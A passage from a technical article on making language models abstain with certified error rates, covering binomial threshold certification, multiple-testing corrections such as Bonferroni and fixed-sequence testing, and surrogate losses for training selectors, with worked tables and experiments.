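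How the programs are grouped matters just as much. When Wei and colleagues grouped one model's programs with an entailment classifier, the system accepted about 5% of the correct programs and 5% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than chance. Adding a second model helped most when the two models came from different families, but for gpt-oss-120B it didn't improve the correlation between entropy and correctness.

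### Same target, different coverage

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong, and the user accepts a selective risk of up to 10%. Two confidence scores rank the same answers from highest to lowest, and the table shows the number of wrong answers in each block of 200.

| Answers, by rank | Wrong, score A | Risk so far, A | Wrong, score B | Risk so far, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 4 | 2% | 20 | 10% |
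| 201–400 | 16 | 5% | 50 | 17.5% |
| 401–600 | 40 | 10% | 65 | 22.5% |
| 601–800 | 80 | 17.5% | 75 | 26.3% |
| 801–1,000 | 160 | 30% | 90 | 30% |

When the cutoff is at the end of a block, both scores meet the limit exactly, but the model answers 600 questions using A and only 200 using B. A perfect ranking would let it answer about 778.

Lee and colleagues found a gap of this size with GPT-3.5-Turbo. On questions from SQuAD, with an error limit of 15%, their method reached 86% coverage with the answer's probability as the score and 22% with sample agreement. Some of that gap may come from how the method picks its threshold, because only 1.7% of the answers returned under sample agreement were wrong, far below the limit. On Natural Questions, with a limit of 25%, sample agreement did better, reaching 78% coverage. With answer probability, the method couldn't certify any threshold and used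 a fallback that gave 28% coverage.

A poor score lowers coverage, but it doesn't invalidate a certificate. To certify a threshold, a procedure counts the wrong answers among the calibration answers that pass it. That count is valid however well or badly the score ranks answers, as long as the score was fixed before anyone used the calibration labels. With a random score, the model above would be wrong about 30% of the time at every threshold, so a sound procedure would almost never certify a 10% limit.

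Salem and colleagues compared several scores under one method of error control, using Qwen3-4B on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The model answered about 85% of the questions with scores based on its own probabilities, 77% with a trained combination of scores, and only 5% with a linear probe trained to predict correctness. The probe's low rate more likely comes from ranking too many wrong answers near the top than from poor calibration, which is the explanation Salem and colleagues give. A threshold chosen from data can adapt to any rescaling of the scores that keeps their order.

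## How a threshold can be certified to meet a target error rate

Certifying a threshold means using the calibration set to show, at a chosen confidence level, that the selective risk at that threshold is at most $\alpha$. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, write this guarantee as one probability inside another:

$$P_{\text{calibration set}}\Bigl(P(\text{answer wrong} \mid \text{answer returned}) \le \alpha\Bigr) \ge 1-\delta.$$

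The inner probability is the selective risk, taken over future questions with the selector held fixed. The outer probability is taken over the calibration sets that the researchers might have drawn.

Suppose 1,000 companies each draw their own calibration set from the same population of questions and run the same procedure, with a target risk of 5% and a confidence level of 95%. On average, at least 950 of them will deploy a selector whose selective risk is at most 5%. The rest may exceed the limit by a little or a lot, and no company can tell from its own calibration data whether it was unlucky. A company with a sound selector can still see eight errors in one batch of 100 answers, because the limit applies to the long-run rate. (Some methods guarantee an average over calibration sets, which is a different promise.)

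### Why the observed error rate is not enough

The most permissive threshold whose observed error rate is below $\alpha$ may still have a true error rate above $\alpha$, because of sampling error. This can happen even when only one threshold is tested. If the true selective risk is 7% and 200 calibration answers pass the threshold, there is about a one in six chance of seeing ten errors or fewer, an observed error rate of 5% or less.

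Choosing among thresholds makes the problem worse. Suppose the true risk rises with coverage and reaches $\alpha$ at a certain threshold. About half the time, the observed error rate there is at or below $\alpha$, and the procedure then picks that threshold or a more permissive one. It therefore overshoots the target roughly half the time, and each additional threshold adds another chance that the observed rate is low by luck.

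### The exact binomial bound

A threshold sorts calibration answers into those that are withheld, accepted and right, or accepted and wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) uses these categories to show that, if the threshold is chosen before anyone looks at the calibration labels, the number of errors $k$ follows a binomial distribution given the number $n$ of accepted answers. That is the distribution of the number of heads in $n$ flips of a coin whose chance of heads is the selective risk.

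The bound comes from asking how high the risk could be before so few errors became implausible. It is the value $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

The left side is the probability of $k$ or fewer errors if the risk is $b$. For any risk above $b$, that probability is below $\delta$. The threshold passes if $b \le \alpha$. The value $b$ is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bound. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that no tighter numerical bound is possible in this setting. Lee and colleagues use the same bound for generated text.

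With no errors, the sum has only one term, $(1-b)^n = \delta$, so certifying a limit of $\alpha$ takes

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

accepted answers. At 95% confidence, that is 59 answers for a limit of 5% and 299 for a limit of 1%. Each error raises the requirement.

| Errors among accepted answers | Accepted answers needed for 5% | Accepted answers needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
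| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

These are minimums, and a good selector can easily fail certification with them. A selector with a true selective risk of 1% has only a 55% chance of making no errors in 59 accepted answers. With 124 accepted answers, two errors are allowed, and its chance of being certified at the 5% limit rises to 87%.

The counts include only accepted answers, but people have to label the whole calibration set unless they know the threshold beforehand. If the threshold accepts a fifth of the questions, they have to label about 295 questions to get 59 accepted answers, and about 1,495 to get 299.

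If 10 of 200 accepted answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the 95% upper bound is 8.3%. The threshold would therefore pass a limit of 10% but fail a limit of 5%. To pass the 5% limit with 10 errors, the threshold would need at least 336 accepted answers, an observed error rate of about 3%.

Dong and Shinnou also offer a simpler bound based on Hoeffding's inequality,

$$\frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

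Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid upper bound on the error rate, but the bound is much looser than the exact binomial one when errors are rare. At 95% confidence, it gives 13.7% for 10 errors in 200 accepted answers, and certifying a 5% error rate takes 600 accepted answers even with no errors. There is little reason to use it for right-or-wrong labels, since a computer can solve the exact binomial equation quickly.

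The same arithmetic applies to experiments that check these methods. Salem and colleagues saw no violations of the error limit in 500 trials, but they point out that the true violation rate could still be about 0.6%.

The binomial distribution requires the calibration questions to be independent. Dong and Shinnou state only the weaker assumption of exchangeability, which means that the order of the questions carries no information, but their proof uses independence.

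### The price of trying several thresholds

The bound holds for one threshold chosen in advance. If someone tries many thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes, the chance that it misses the target error rate is more than $\delta$.

Suppose the true selective risk is just above 5% at every threshold, so none should pass. A researcher goes down the ranked calibration answers and computes the ordinary 95% bound after each one. The bound can first fall to 5% after 59 answers, if none is wrong. It can also do so after 93 answers with at most one error, or after 124 with at most two. Each of these checks has at most a 5% chance of passing by luck, but the chance that at least one passes by the 208th answer is about 13%.

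Several recent methods do something similar. Wang and colleagues choose the largest uncertainty threshold that passes at the full $\delta$. Dong and Shinnou prove their theorem for $K$ thresholds fixed in advance and tested at $\delta/K$, but their published algorithm scans every calibration score at the full $\delta$, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Salem and colleagues divide $\delta$ among groups of questions but not among the 100 thresholds they try within each group. Assuming that the risk never falls as coverage grows doesn't help, because the example above, where the risk is flat, already satisfies that assumption.

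The Bonferroni correction divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds, $K$. If each of the $K$ bounds fails with probability at most $\delta/K$, the chance that any fails is at most $\delta$. For the case with 10 errors in 200 accepted answers, the bound rises from 8.3% to 10.4% with ten thresholds and to about 12% with a hundred. With no errors, the number of accepted answers needed for a 5% limit rises from 59 to 104 with ten thresholds and to 149 with a hundred. This number grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of $K$.

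Still, the correction is often stricter than necessary, because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same answers and their bounds tend to fail together. In the scan above, 208 checks raised the chance of a false pass to only 13%.

### Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, uses a binary search to reduce the number of thresholds it tests. Given $m$ labelled calibration examples, it works as follows.

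1. Sort the examples by confidence score.
2. Set the threshold at the score of the middle example, and count how many examples pass and how many of those are wrong.
3. Compute the exact binomial bound, using $\delta/\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ in place of $\delta$.
4. If the bound is below the target, try a more permissive threshold, halfway through the remaining range. Otherwise try a stricter one.
5. Stop after $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ steps, and return the last threshold together with its bound.

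With 5,000 examples, the search takes 13 steps, so each bound uses $\delta/13$. Testing every example's score as a threshold would require $\delta/5000$.

The proof has a gap because it applies the bound to each of the 13 thresholds as if they had been fixed beforehand, but the search chooses later thresholds using earlier results on the same data. If a stricter threshold never has a higher true risk, dividing $\delta$ by 13 is still enough for a search over a fixed list of thresholds. Once a safe threshold fails its test, the search moves to stricter ones, which are also safe, so a false pass can only happen along a single path of at most 13 thresholds. If the risk can rise as the threshold gets stricter, there may be more such paths, and the cautious choice is to divide $\delta$ by the number of thresholds the search could reach.

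In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv also ran the algorithm on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of images, and on ImageNet, a much larger collection. As in the CIFAR-10 test, they set $\delta$ to 0.001. On ImageNet, they counted errors both for the network's single best guess and for its five best guesses, where an error means that all five are wrong. Here are some of the results on the test half of the data.

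| Images and network | Target risk | Coverage | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2% | 21% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 10% | 60% | 9.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, one guess | 2% | 26% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, one guess | 10% | 65% | 9.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, five guesses | 2% | 59% | 1.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, five guesses | 5% | 88% | 4.6% |

The test error was below the target in all 38 combinations the paper reports, but the published bounds look too tight for the stated confidence. For the 1% target on CIFAR-10, the reported coverage and error rate imply 31 errors among 3,911 accepted calibration images. The paper gives a bound of 0.99%, but the exact bound from those counts is about 1.3% with $\delta = 0.001$, and about 1.5% once $\delta$ is divided by 13. A bound of 0.99% corresponds to about 88% confidence. The algorithm doesn't depend on these figures,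 but they are weak evidence of how much coverage it can offer at 99.9% confidence.

The confidence level also applies to each target separately. Geifman and El-Yaniv did not correct for reporting six or seven targets per data set. Even with correct bounds, they could claim only 99.3% confidence that seven certificates all hold at once.

### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, put the problem in a more general form. They treat each threshold as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis for a threshold $\lambda$ is that it is unsafe:

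$$H_\lambda: \text{selective risk at } \lambda > \alpha.$$

Rejecting this hypothesis certifies the threshold. The p-value is the probability of seeing so few errors if the risk were exactly $\alpha$,

$$p_\lambda = P\bigl(\text{Binomial}(n_\lambda, \alpha) \le k_\lambda\bigr),$$

where $n_\lambda$ is the number of accepted calibration answers and $k_\lambda$ is the number of errors among them. A p-value of at most $\delta$ is equivalent to an exact upper bound of at most $\alpha$, so for a single threshold nothing has changed.

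Statisticians already have many ways to test several hypotheses while keeping the chance of even one false rejection below $\delta$. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that any of these methods can be used to certify thresholds. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every certified threshold meets the target error rate, so the user can choose the one with the highest coverage, even by reusing the same calibration data.

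Bonferroni is one such method. Another is fixed-sequence testing, which doesn't divide $\delta$. The researcher fixes an order in advance, usually from strict to permissive, tests each threshold at the full $\delta$, and stops at the first failure. To certify any unsafe threshold, the procedure must certify the first unsafe one in the order, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. This holds even if risk doesn't change steadily with the threshold. A poor order can make the procedure stop early, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

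Here is an invented calibration set of 1,000 answers, with five thresholds chosen in advance and a target error rate of 10% at 95% confidence. The last column uses $\delta/5 = 0.01$.

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error | Bound with δ = 0.05 | Bound with δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 2 | 2.0% | 6.2% | 8.1% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 0.80 | 400 | 26 | 6.5% | 8.9% | 9.9% |
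| 0.70 | 600 | 46 | 7.7% | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| 0.60 | 800 | 76 | 9.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |

Choosing the threshold by observed error alone would give 0.60 and 80% coverage, with no guarantee. Fixed-sequence testing passes the first four thresholds and stops at 0.60, so it certifies 0.70, where the model answers 60% of the questions. Bonferroni certifies only 0.80, where the model answers 40%. The two methods differ because the p-value at 0.70 is about 0.03, which is below the 0.05 cutoff for fixed-sequence testing but above the 0.01 cutoff for Bonferroni.

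At a threshold of 0.70, fixed-sequence testing certifies that the error rate is at most 10%. It doesn't certify the 9.7% in the table, because that would be a stricter target chosen after seeing the data. Under Bonferroni, all five bounds in the last column hold at once with 95% confidence, so the user can quote any of them.

Fixed-sequence testing can fail when the strictest thresholds accept very few answers. With a target error rate of 10%, a threshold that accepts 20 answers can't pass at 95% confidence even if all of them are correct, because passing requires at least 29 accepted answers. If that threshold were tested first, the procedure would stop there and certify nothing. In their ImageNet test, Angelopoulos and colleagues dropped every threshold that accepted fewer than 25 of the 5,000 calibration images. At their target of 15% and confidence level of 90%, a threshold that accepts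 25 images passes if at most one is wrong.

Another remedy is to start from several places in the order and divide $\delta$ by the number of starting points. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared this with Bonferroni on PopQA, a question set with many little-known facts. They had GPT-5 mini state its confidence in each answer, used a fifth of the 14,267 questions for calibration, and tested 101 thresholds at 95% confidence. Bonferroni therefore used $0.05/101$ per threshold, while ten starting points allowed $0.05/10$ per start.

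With a limit of 20%, ten starts raised coverage from 19.7% to 23.2% when the prompt specified a point for a right answer and a penalty for a wrong one. Adding a reward for abstaining changed the figures to 25.2% and 27.0%. But with Zong and colleagues' full prompt, which also included advice about honesty and evidence, Bonferroni reached 16% coverage and the ten starts certified no threshold. The threshold that Bonferroni found probably lay between two starting points, where no sequence could reach it. At limits of 30% and 40%, the methods differed by at most about two percentage points.

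Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a method that passes the error allowance of each certified threshold on to neighbouring thresholds. Fixed-sequence testing is a special case of this method. They also tried bounds that hold for every possible threshold at once, but these performed poorly. Such bounds guarantee more than the user needs, which is a single good threshold.

### When no threshold passes

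Sometimes the calibration data don't support any threshold. Dong and Shinnou's algorithm then returns a message that the risk level is unattainable, and Zong and colleagues' system withholds every answer, but both satisfy the guarantee only trivially.

Zong and colleagues had this problem at a limit of 10%, where Bonferroni and the ten starts both failed under all three prompts. They attribute the Bonferroni failure to the small calibration set and the correction for 101 thresholds. With that correction, even a threshold with no errors needs 73 accepted answers. The ranking may also have contributed. Between 13% and 17% of the answers that Bonferroni certified at the 20% limit were wrong, so meeting a 10% limit would have required a smaller and more reliable group at the top of the ranking.

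More calibration data can't solve every case, because the model's own accuracy sets a limit. As with the decontextualization outputs, even a perfect ranking can't raise coverage above the share of right answers divided by $1-\alpha$. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) turns this into the smallest share of questions on which any valid method must abstain. If the model is wrong on a share $\mu$ of all questions, and $\mu$ exceeds $\alpha$, that share is

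$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

On a task of finding names in text, a model with 72 billion parameters was wrong 24% of the time, so it must abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs to meet a 10% error limit. A model with 3 billion parameters was wrong 42% of the time, so it must abstain on at least 35.6%. GPT-5 mini got about 53% of its PopQA answers wrong without being invited to abstain. By the same formula, it could still answer about half the questions within a 10% limit if its answers were perfectly ranked, so its accuracy alone doesn't explain why Zong and colleagues could certify nothing.

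A method that can't certify the target error rate can report the lowest bound it can certify, rather than withhold everything, and let the user decide whether that is good enough. In the table with five thresholds, a user who wanted 5% would get no certificate, but Bonferroni would support a claim that the error rate is at most 8.1% at 10% coverage. That claim is valid because the five corrected bounds hold simultaneously. If a researcher used fixed-sequence testing to try a 5% limit, then 6%, then 7%, until one passed, the problem of repeated attempts would return unless the researcher also corrected for the number of limits.

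Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm always returns a threshold and its bound, so the user has to check whether the bound meets the target. If every test fails, the search keeps moving to stricter thresholds and ends with only one or two accepted examples. The bound is then close to 100%, even if the search passed over a threshold with a much lower bound.

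## Training a rule for abstaining with a surrogate loss

The certification methods above take the confidence score as given and choose only the threshold. One can also train the selector directly, so that the penalty for abstaining shapes the scores. The obvious quantity to minimise is Chow's rejection loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and $c$ for an abstention.

Training makes many small changes to a model's weights, each in the direction that lowers the loss. The rejection loss gives no such direction. Suppose a selector returns answers that score above zero, and a wrong answer scores 0.3. Lowering the score to 0.2 leaves the loss at 1, and the loss drops abruptly to $c$ only when the score reaches zero. Searching through the combinations of returned and withheld answers doesn't help either. Mohri and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in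 a reasonable time.

Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014), in *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices*, describe the usual solution, which is to minimise a convex surrogate loss instead. A surrogate changes gradually with the score, so training can follow its slope. "Convex" means that its graph is bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The surrogate is convex as a function of the score, but if a neural network produces the score, the loss need not be convex in the network's weights. Researchers often choose a surrogate that is never below the rejection loss, so that a small surrogate loss implies a small rejection loss. But that isn't enough, because the score that minimises the surrogate may still have the wrong sign.

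### From one function to two

Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, solved this problem for two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. They train one function $f$, whose sign gives the predicted class, and the classifier abstains when $f(x)$ is close to zero. Their surrogate depends on $z = y f(x)$, which is positive when the prediction is right:

$$\varphi(z) = \begin{cases} 1 - \frac{1-c}{c}\,z & \text{if } z < 0 \\ 1 - z & \text{if } 0 \le z < 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } z \ge 1. \end{cases}$$

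The steeper slope on the left makes the minimum of the expected loss agree with Chow's rule. With $c = 0.2$, the loss is four times as steep for wrong predictions as for right ones. Suppose the label is $+1$ with probability $p$. Moving $f(x)$ from 0 to 1 subtracts $p$ from the expected loss and adds $4(1-p)$, so it reduces the loss only if $p$ is above 0.8. Moving $f(x)$ from 0 to $-1$ reduces the loss only if $p$ is below 0.2. In between, the best value is 0 and the classifier abstains.

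Bartlett and Wegkamp also prove that if the classifier abstains whenever $|f(x)| \le 1/2$, its excess rejection loss is at most $2c$ times its excess surrogate loss. The excess is the expected loss minus the lowest attainable expected loss. Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues derived a related loss in *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option* (2008). Minimizing it gives accurate probability estimates only near the two cutoffs, because accuracy elsewhere doesn't affect the decision.

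In *Learning with Rejection* (2016), Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri objected to using one function both to predict and to decide when to abstain. Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 10. Below 4, 60% of the labels are negative and 40% are positive, and above 4 they are all positive. The best predictor with a single cutoff puts it at 4. If abstaining counts as 0.1 of an error, the best rule abstains on everything below 4. But a classifier that abstains within a fixed distance of its cutoff would also have to abstain on everything between 4 and 8, where it is never wrong.

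This doesn't contradict the earlier result that the best selector is a threshold on the true chance of error. The distance from the cutoff is simply a bad measure of that chance here. Cortes and her co-authors therefore train two functions together, a predictor $h$ and a rejector $r$, which can depend on the input in different ways. For one of their surrogates, they prove that the excess rejection loss is at most

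$$\frac{1}{(1-c)(1-2c)}$$

times the excess surrogate loss. This factor is about 1.2 at $c = 0.05$ and 8.3 at $c = 0.4$. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Boosting with Abstention*, extended the approach to boosting, which builds a strong rule out of many simple ones.

### Why text needs a fixed predictor

Training a predictor and a rejector together requires checking whether any candidate predictor is right on any training example. In classification, this means comparing the predicted label with the correct one. Text generation is harder to check because every change to the predictor can produce new outputs, and the training data contain only one or a few of the acceptable answers, so someone would have to judge the new outputs after every change.

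Mohri and colleagues avoid this by training the language model first, in the ordinary way, and then leaving it alone. People label its outputs once, with $y = +1$ for an acceptable output and $y = -1$ for an unacceptable one. The only thing left to learn is the selector. It gives each question and its answer a score $r(x)$, and the system returns the answer if $r(x) > 0$. (In the first section, $r(x)$ was the chance of error. Here it is the selector's score, and $\eta(x)$ is the chance that the answer is right.)

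With the predictor fixed, it no longer matters how many acceptable answers exist, because the selector only sorts one model's answers into two groups.

Mohri and colleagues point out that minimising the rejection loss is then a form of cost-sensitive classification, in which some mistakes are weighted more heavily than others. A wrong answer has a loss of $c$ even if the selector withholds it, so returning it adds a further $1-c$. Withholding a right answer adds $c$. At $c = 0.05$, returning a wrong answer therefore adds 19 times as much loss as withholding a right one.

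### The exponential surrogate

The surrogate that Mohri and colleagues propose is

$$e^{A(r(x)-y)/2} + c\,e^{-B\,r(x)},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are positive constants. The first term grows with the score and penalises returning wrong answers. The second shrinks with the score and penalises abstaining.

The surrogate loss is never below the rejection loss. If the system returns a wrong answer, then $y=-1$ and $r(x)>0$, so $r(x)-y$ is positive and the first term is greater than 1. If the system abstains, then $r(x)\le 0$, so $e^{-Br(x)}$ is at least 1 and the second term is at least $c$. If the system returns a right answer, the rejection loss is 0 and the surrogate is positive.

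Any positive $A$ and $B$ give an upper bound, but most pairs put the minimum in the wrong place. Consider answers with the same chance $\eta$ of being right. Their average surrogate loss at a score of $r$ is

$$e^{Ar/2}\,I(\eta) + c\,e^{-Br}, \qquad I(\eta) = \eta\,e^{-A/2} + (1-\eta)\,e^{A/2}.$$

At $r=0$, the slope of this curve is

$$\frac{A}{2}\,I(\eta) - Bc.$$

If the slope is negative, the minimum is at a positive score and the ideal selector returns the answer. If the slope is positive, the selector withholds it. Chow's rule returns an answer when its chance of being right is above $1-c$, so the slope should be zero at exactly $\eta = 1-c$. This gives

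$$\frac{2Bc}{A} = I(1-c) = c\,e^{A/2} + (1-c)\,e^{-A/2}.$$

Since $I(\eta)$ falls as $\eta$ rises, the slope then also has the right sign everywhere else. We can choose one constant freely, and the condition determines the other.

For $c=0.05$ and $A=2$, the right side is about 0.485 and $B$ is about 9.7. The natural-looking choice $B=1$ would make the slope at zero positive even for answers that are certain to be right, so a perfectly trained selector would withhold everything. With $B=20$, it would return every answer with more than a 73% chance of being right, although the correct threshold for $c=0.05$ is 95%. In both cases the surrogate is convex, smooth and above the rejection loss, but minimising it gives the wrong rule.

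With the correct $B$, the ideal score is

$$r_0 = \frac{1}{B + A/2}\,\ln\frac{I(1-c)}{I(\eta)}.$$

The score is about 0.026 for an answer that is certain to be right, 0 for one with a 95% chance of being right, $-0.108$ at 50% and $-0.161$ for one that is certain to be wrong. The score isn't a probability. Only its sign matters, so Mohri and colleagues describe the loss as having a built-in threshold of zero.

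### What consistency means

A surrogate loss is Bayes-consistent if, whenever the expected surrogate loss of a sequence of selectors $r_1, r_2, \dots$ approaches its lowest possible value, their expected rejection loss also approaches its lowest possible value.

This guarantee is fairly weak. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) points out that it applies only when training can choose among all possible functions. Real training chooses from a limited class, such as linear functions or networks of a certain size. The guarantee also holds only in the limit, and convergence could be arbitrarily slow, so it does not cover a selector that almost minimises the surrogate.

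An $\mathcal H$-consistency bound addresses both problems. Here $\mathcal H$ is the class of rules that training can choose from. For every rule in the class and every distribution of questions, the bound has the form

$$\text{excess rejection loss} + M_{\text{rej}} \le \Gamma\bigl(\text{excess surrogate loss} + M_{\text{sur}}\bigr),$$

where each excess is measured against the best rule in $\mathcal H$, and $\Gamma$ is an increasing function with $\Gamma(0)=0$.

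The terms $M_{\text{rej}}$ and $M_{\text{sur}}$ are minimizability gaps. The gap for a loss is the lowest average loss that a single rule in the class can reach, minus the average loss from picking the best rule in the class separately for each question. Suppose half of the answers are certainly right, half are certainly wrong, and $c=0.3$. If $\mathcal H$ contains only rules that give every answer the same score, the best rule withholds everything and has a loss of 0.3. Picking a rule separately for each question would return the right answers and withhold the wrong ones, for an average loss of 0.15, so the gap is $0.3-0.15=0.15$.

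More training doesn't reduce this gap, because the gap depends only on the class and the questions. Both gaps are zero for the class of all functions, provided the loss at a question depends only on the scores at that question. An $\mathcal H$-consistency bound for that class therefore implies Bayes-consistency.

### The square-root bound

Mohri and colleagues prove such a bound in their Theorem 5. Write $\bar I$ for $c\,e^{A/2}+(1-c)\,e^{-A/2}$ and suppose that $2Bc/A = \bar I$. Then, for the class of all functions,

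$$\text{excess rejection loss} \le \frac{2}{e^{A/2}-e^{-A/2}}\sqrt{\frac{(c+\bar I)\,\bar I}{c}\times\text{excess surrogate loss}}.$$

The proof compares the losses one question at a time. A wrong decision about an answer adds $|\eta-(1-c)|$ to the selector's expected loss. Because the surrogate is convex and its minimum is on the correct side of zero, no score on the wrong side gives a lower surrogate loss than a score of zero. The proof shows that the surrogate loss at zero exceeds its minimum by an amount that grows roughly with the square of $|\eta-(1-c)|$, then averages over questions.

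With $c=0.05$ and $A=2$, the bound is

$$\text{excess rejection loss} \le 1.94\sqrt{\text{excess surrogate loss}}.$$

To guarantee an excess rejection loss below 0.01, training would have to bring the surrogate loss within about 0.00003 of its minimum. The square root makes small targets very hard to guarantee, since halving the permitted excess rejection loss means dividing the permitted surrogate excess by four.

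The gap allowed by the bound can occur in practice. Suppose every answer has a 94% chance of being right, and the selector returns them all with scores just above zero. If abstaining incurs a loss of 0.05, the selector should withhold them, so its excess rejection loss is $0.06-0.05=0.01$. The surrogate is only about 0.00005 above its minimum of roughly 0.56, so someone watching the training loss would have little reason to suspect a problem.

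The theorem's bound is slightly too tight for very bad selectors. If all the answers are wrong and the selector returns them with scores just above zero, the excess rejection loss is 0.95 and the excess surrogate loss is about 0.216. For that excess surrogate loss, the theorem's formula allows an excess rejection loss of at most 0.90. The proof relies on an inequality that Mohri and colleagues prove for only part of the range they need. With these constants, the theorem still holds when the excess surrogate loss is below about 0.14, which covers any useful selector.

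A larger $A$ reduces the constant, which falls from 1.94 to about 0.64 at $A=4$, the value in the experiment below. But a larger $A$ also raises the surrogate's penalty for wrong answers, so the surrogate losses at two values of $A$ are on different scales and the constants can't be compared directly.

Mohri and colleagues extend the result to classes whose scores have a limited range, including bounded linear functions and small neural networks. For small excesses, the bound keeps the same square root and constant, but it again includes the minimizability gaps. When $c=0.05$ and $A=2$, a surrogate gap of 0.0001 would weaken the guarantee to 0.019, even if training found the best rule in the class.

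### The sentence-rewriting experiment

Mohri and colleagues tested their loss on the 2,000 labelled sentence rewrites described earlier, 11% of which they counted as wrong. They used four-fold cross-validation, training on 1,500 examples and testing on the other 500 in each of four rounds, with a different test set each time.

They used another large language model, already trained on the rewriting task, as the selector and limited its output to "yes" or "no". Its score was the probability of "yes" minus 0.5, which lies between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, a range wide enough for the ideal scores at every abstention penalty they tried. They set $A=4$ without searching for a better value and trained a separate selector for each of seven penalties between 0.02 and 0.15.

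They compared this with two other methods. The first used the probability that the rewriting model gave to its own output as the confidence score. For the second, they trained the same kind of yes-or-no model on the same labels with cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting probabilities, and then fitted a threshold. They tuned the training settings for the cross-entropy selector but not for their own.

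The methods didn't reach exactly the same error rates, so the table gives each method's coverage at the available points where their error rates are closest, with the error rate among returned rewrites in brackets. The last column gives the highest coverage a perfect ranking could achieve at the error rate in the second column.

| Error rate, roughly | Surrogate loss | Cross-entropy | Model's own probability | Perfect ranking |
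|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 91.2% (6.2%) | 67.7% (6.1%) | 46.7% (6.2%) | 94.9% |
| 5% | 88.1% (5.1%) | 64.4% (5.1%) | 40.5% (5.8%) | 93.8% |
| 3% | 62.1% (3.1%) | 50.9% (3.5%) | 22.5% (2.8%) | 91.8% |
| 2% | 44.8% (1.7%) | 29.8% (1.9%) | 16.8% (1.7%) | 90.5% |

The selector trained with the surrogate loss could halve the error rate, from 11% to 5.5%, while returning 90.6% of the rewrites. At an error rate of about 5%, its coverage was nearly 24 percentage points higher than the cross-entropy selector's. (The paper's discussion pairs 90.6% coverage with an error rate of 5.1%, but its results table gives 5.5%. The 5.1% belongs to the selector with 88.1% coverage.)

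The selector still outperforms the other methods at stricter error rates, but it falls well short of a perfect ranking there. It is also less stable, with a standard deviation in coverage of 10 percentage points across the four splits at 1.7% error. In the strictest setting, with 24.7% coverage and 0.4% error, it returned about 124 rewrites per split, with about half an error on average. These measured error rates aren't guaranteed for new sentences, and the penalty for abstaining doesn't directly set the error rate.

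Mohri and colleagues also ran smaller tests on images of clothing and handwritten Japanese characters. Their loss generally did better than the alternatives, including a version of cross-entropy that weights right answers by $c/(1-c)$, but the improvement was smaller than for the rewrites. They suggest that the image classifier's probabilities were already much better confidence scores than a language model's. They also found it important to give the selector those probabilities as input.

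### Does consistency explain the result?

Mohri and colleagues say that, as far as they know, minimising cross-entropy has no proven guarantee for the rejection loss. But a short argument gives one. Let $\hat\eta(x)$ be the predicted chance that an answer is right, and return the answer if this is above $1-c$. When the decision is wrong, the cutoff lies between $\hat\eta(x)$ and the true chance $\eta(x)$, so the loss from the mistake is at most $|\eta(x)-\hat\eta(x)|$. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the average size of this difference and gives

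$$\text{excess rejection loss} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\times\text{excess cross-entropy}}.$$

This is also a square-root bound, and its constant is about 0.71 whatever the penalty for abstaining. The two losses have different scales, so the constants can't be used to rank them, but they do show that consistency alone can't explain a gap of 24 percentage points.

A more likely explanation is the limited training data, since each training set contained only about 165 wrong rewrites. Cross-entropy penalizes inaccurate probabilities everywhere, including confusing 20% with 40%, which has no effect on a selector with a cutoff at 95%. The exponential surrogate builds the cutoff into training, much as Grandvalet and colleagues proposed for two classes. The experiment supports this explanation on one task but doesn't isolate the cause.

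### More than two classes

Researchers have extended the theory to classification with many classes in two ways. One keeps the predictor and rejector separate. Finding suitable surrogates for this approach was an open problem until Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) solved it. The other, which Mozannar and Sontag introduced in 2020, adds "abstain" to the list of classes. The classifier scores each of the $n$ real classes as well as "abstain", and it abstains if "abstain" scores highest.

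With this extra class, the rejection loss can be written as

$$\mathbf{1}[\text{output}\ne y] + (1-c)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{output}\ne\text{abstain}] - (1-c).$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An abstention gives $1+0-(1-c)=c$, as it should. The last term is constant, so training can ignore it and replace the other two with cross-entropy:

$$-\log q(y\mid x) - (1-c)\log q(\text{abstain}\mid x),$$

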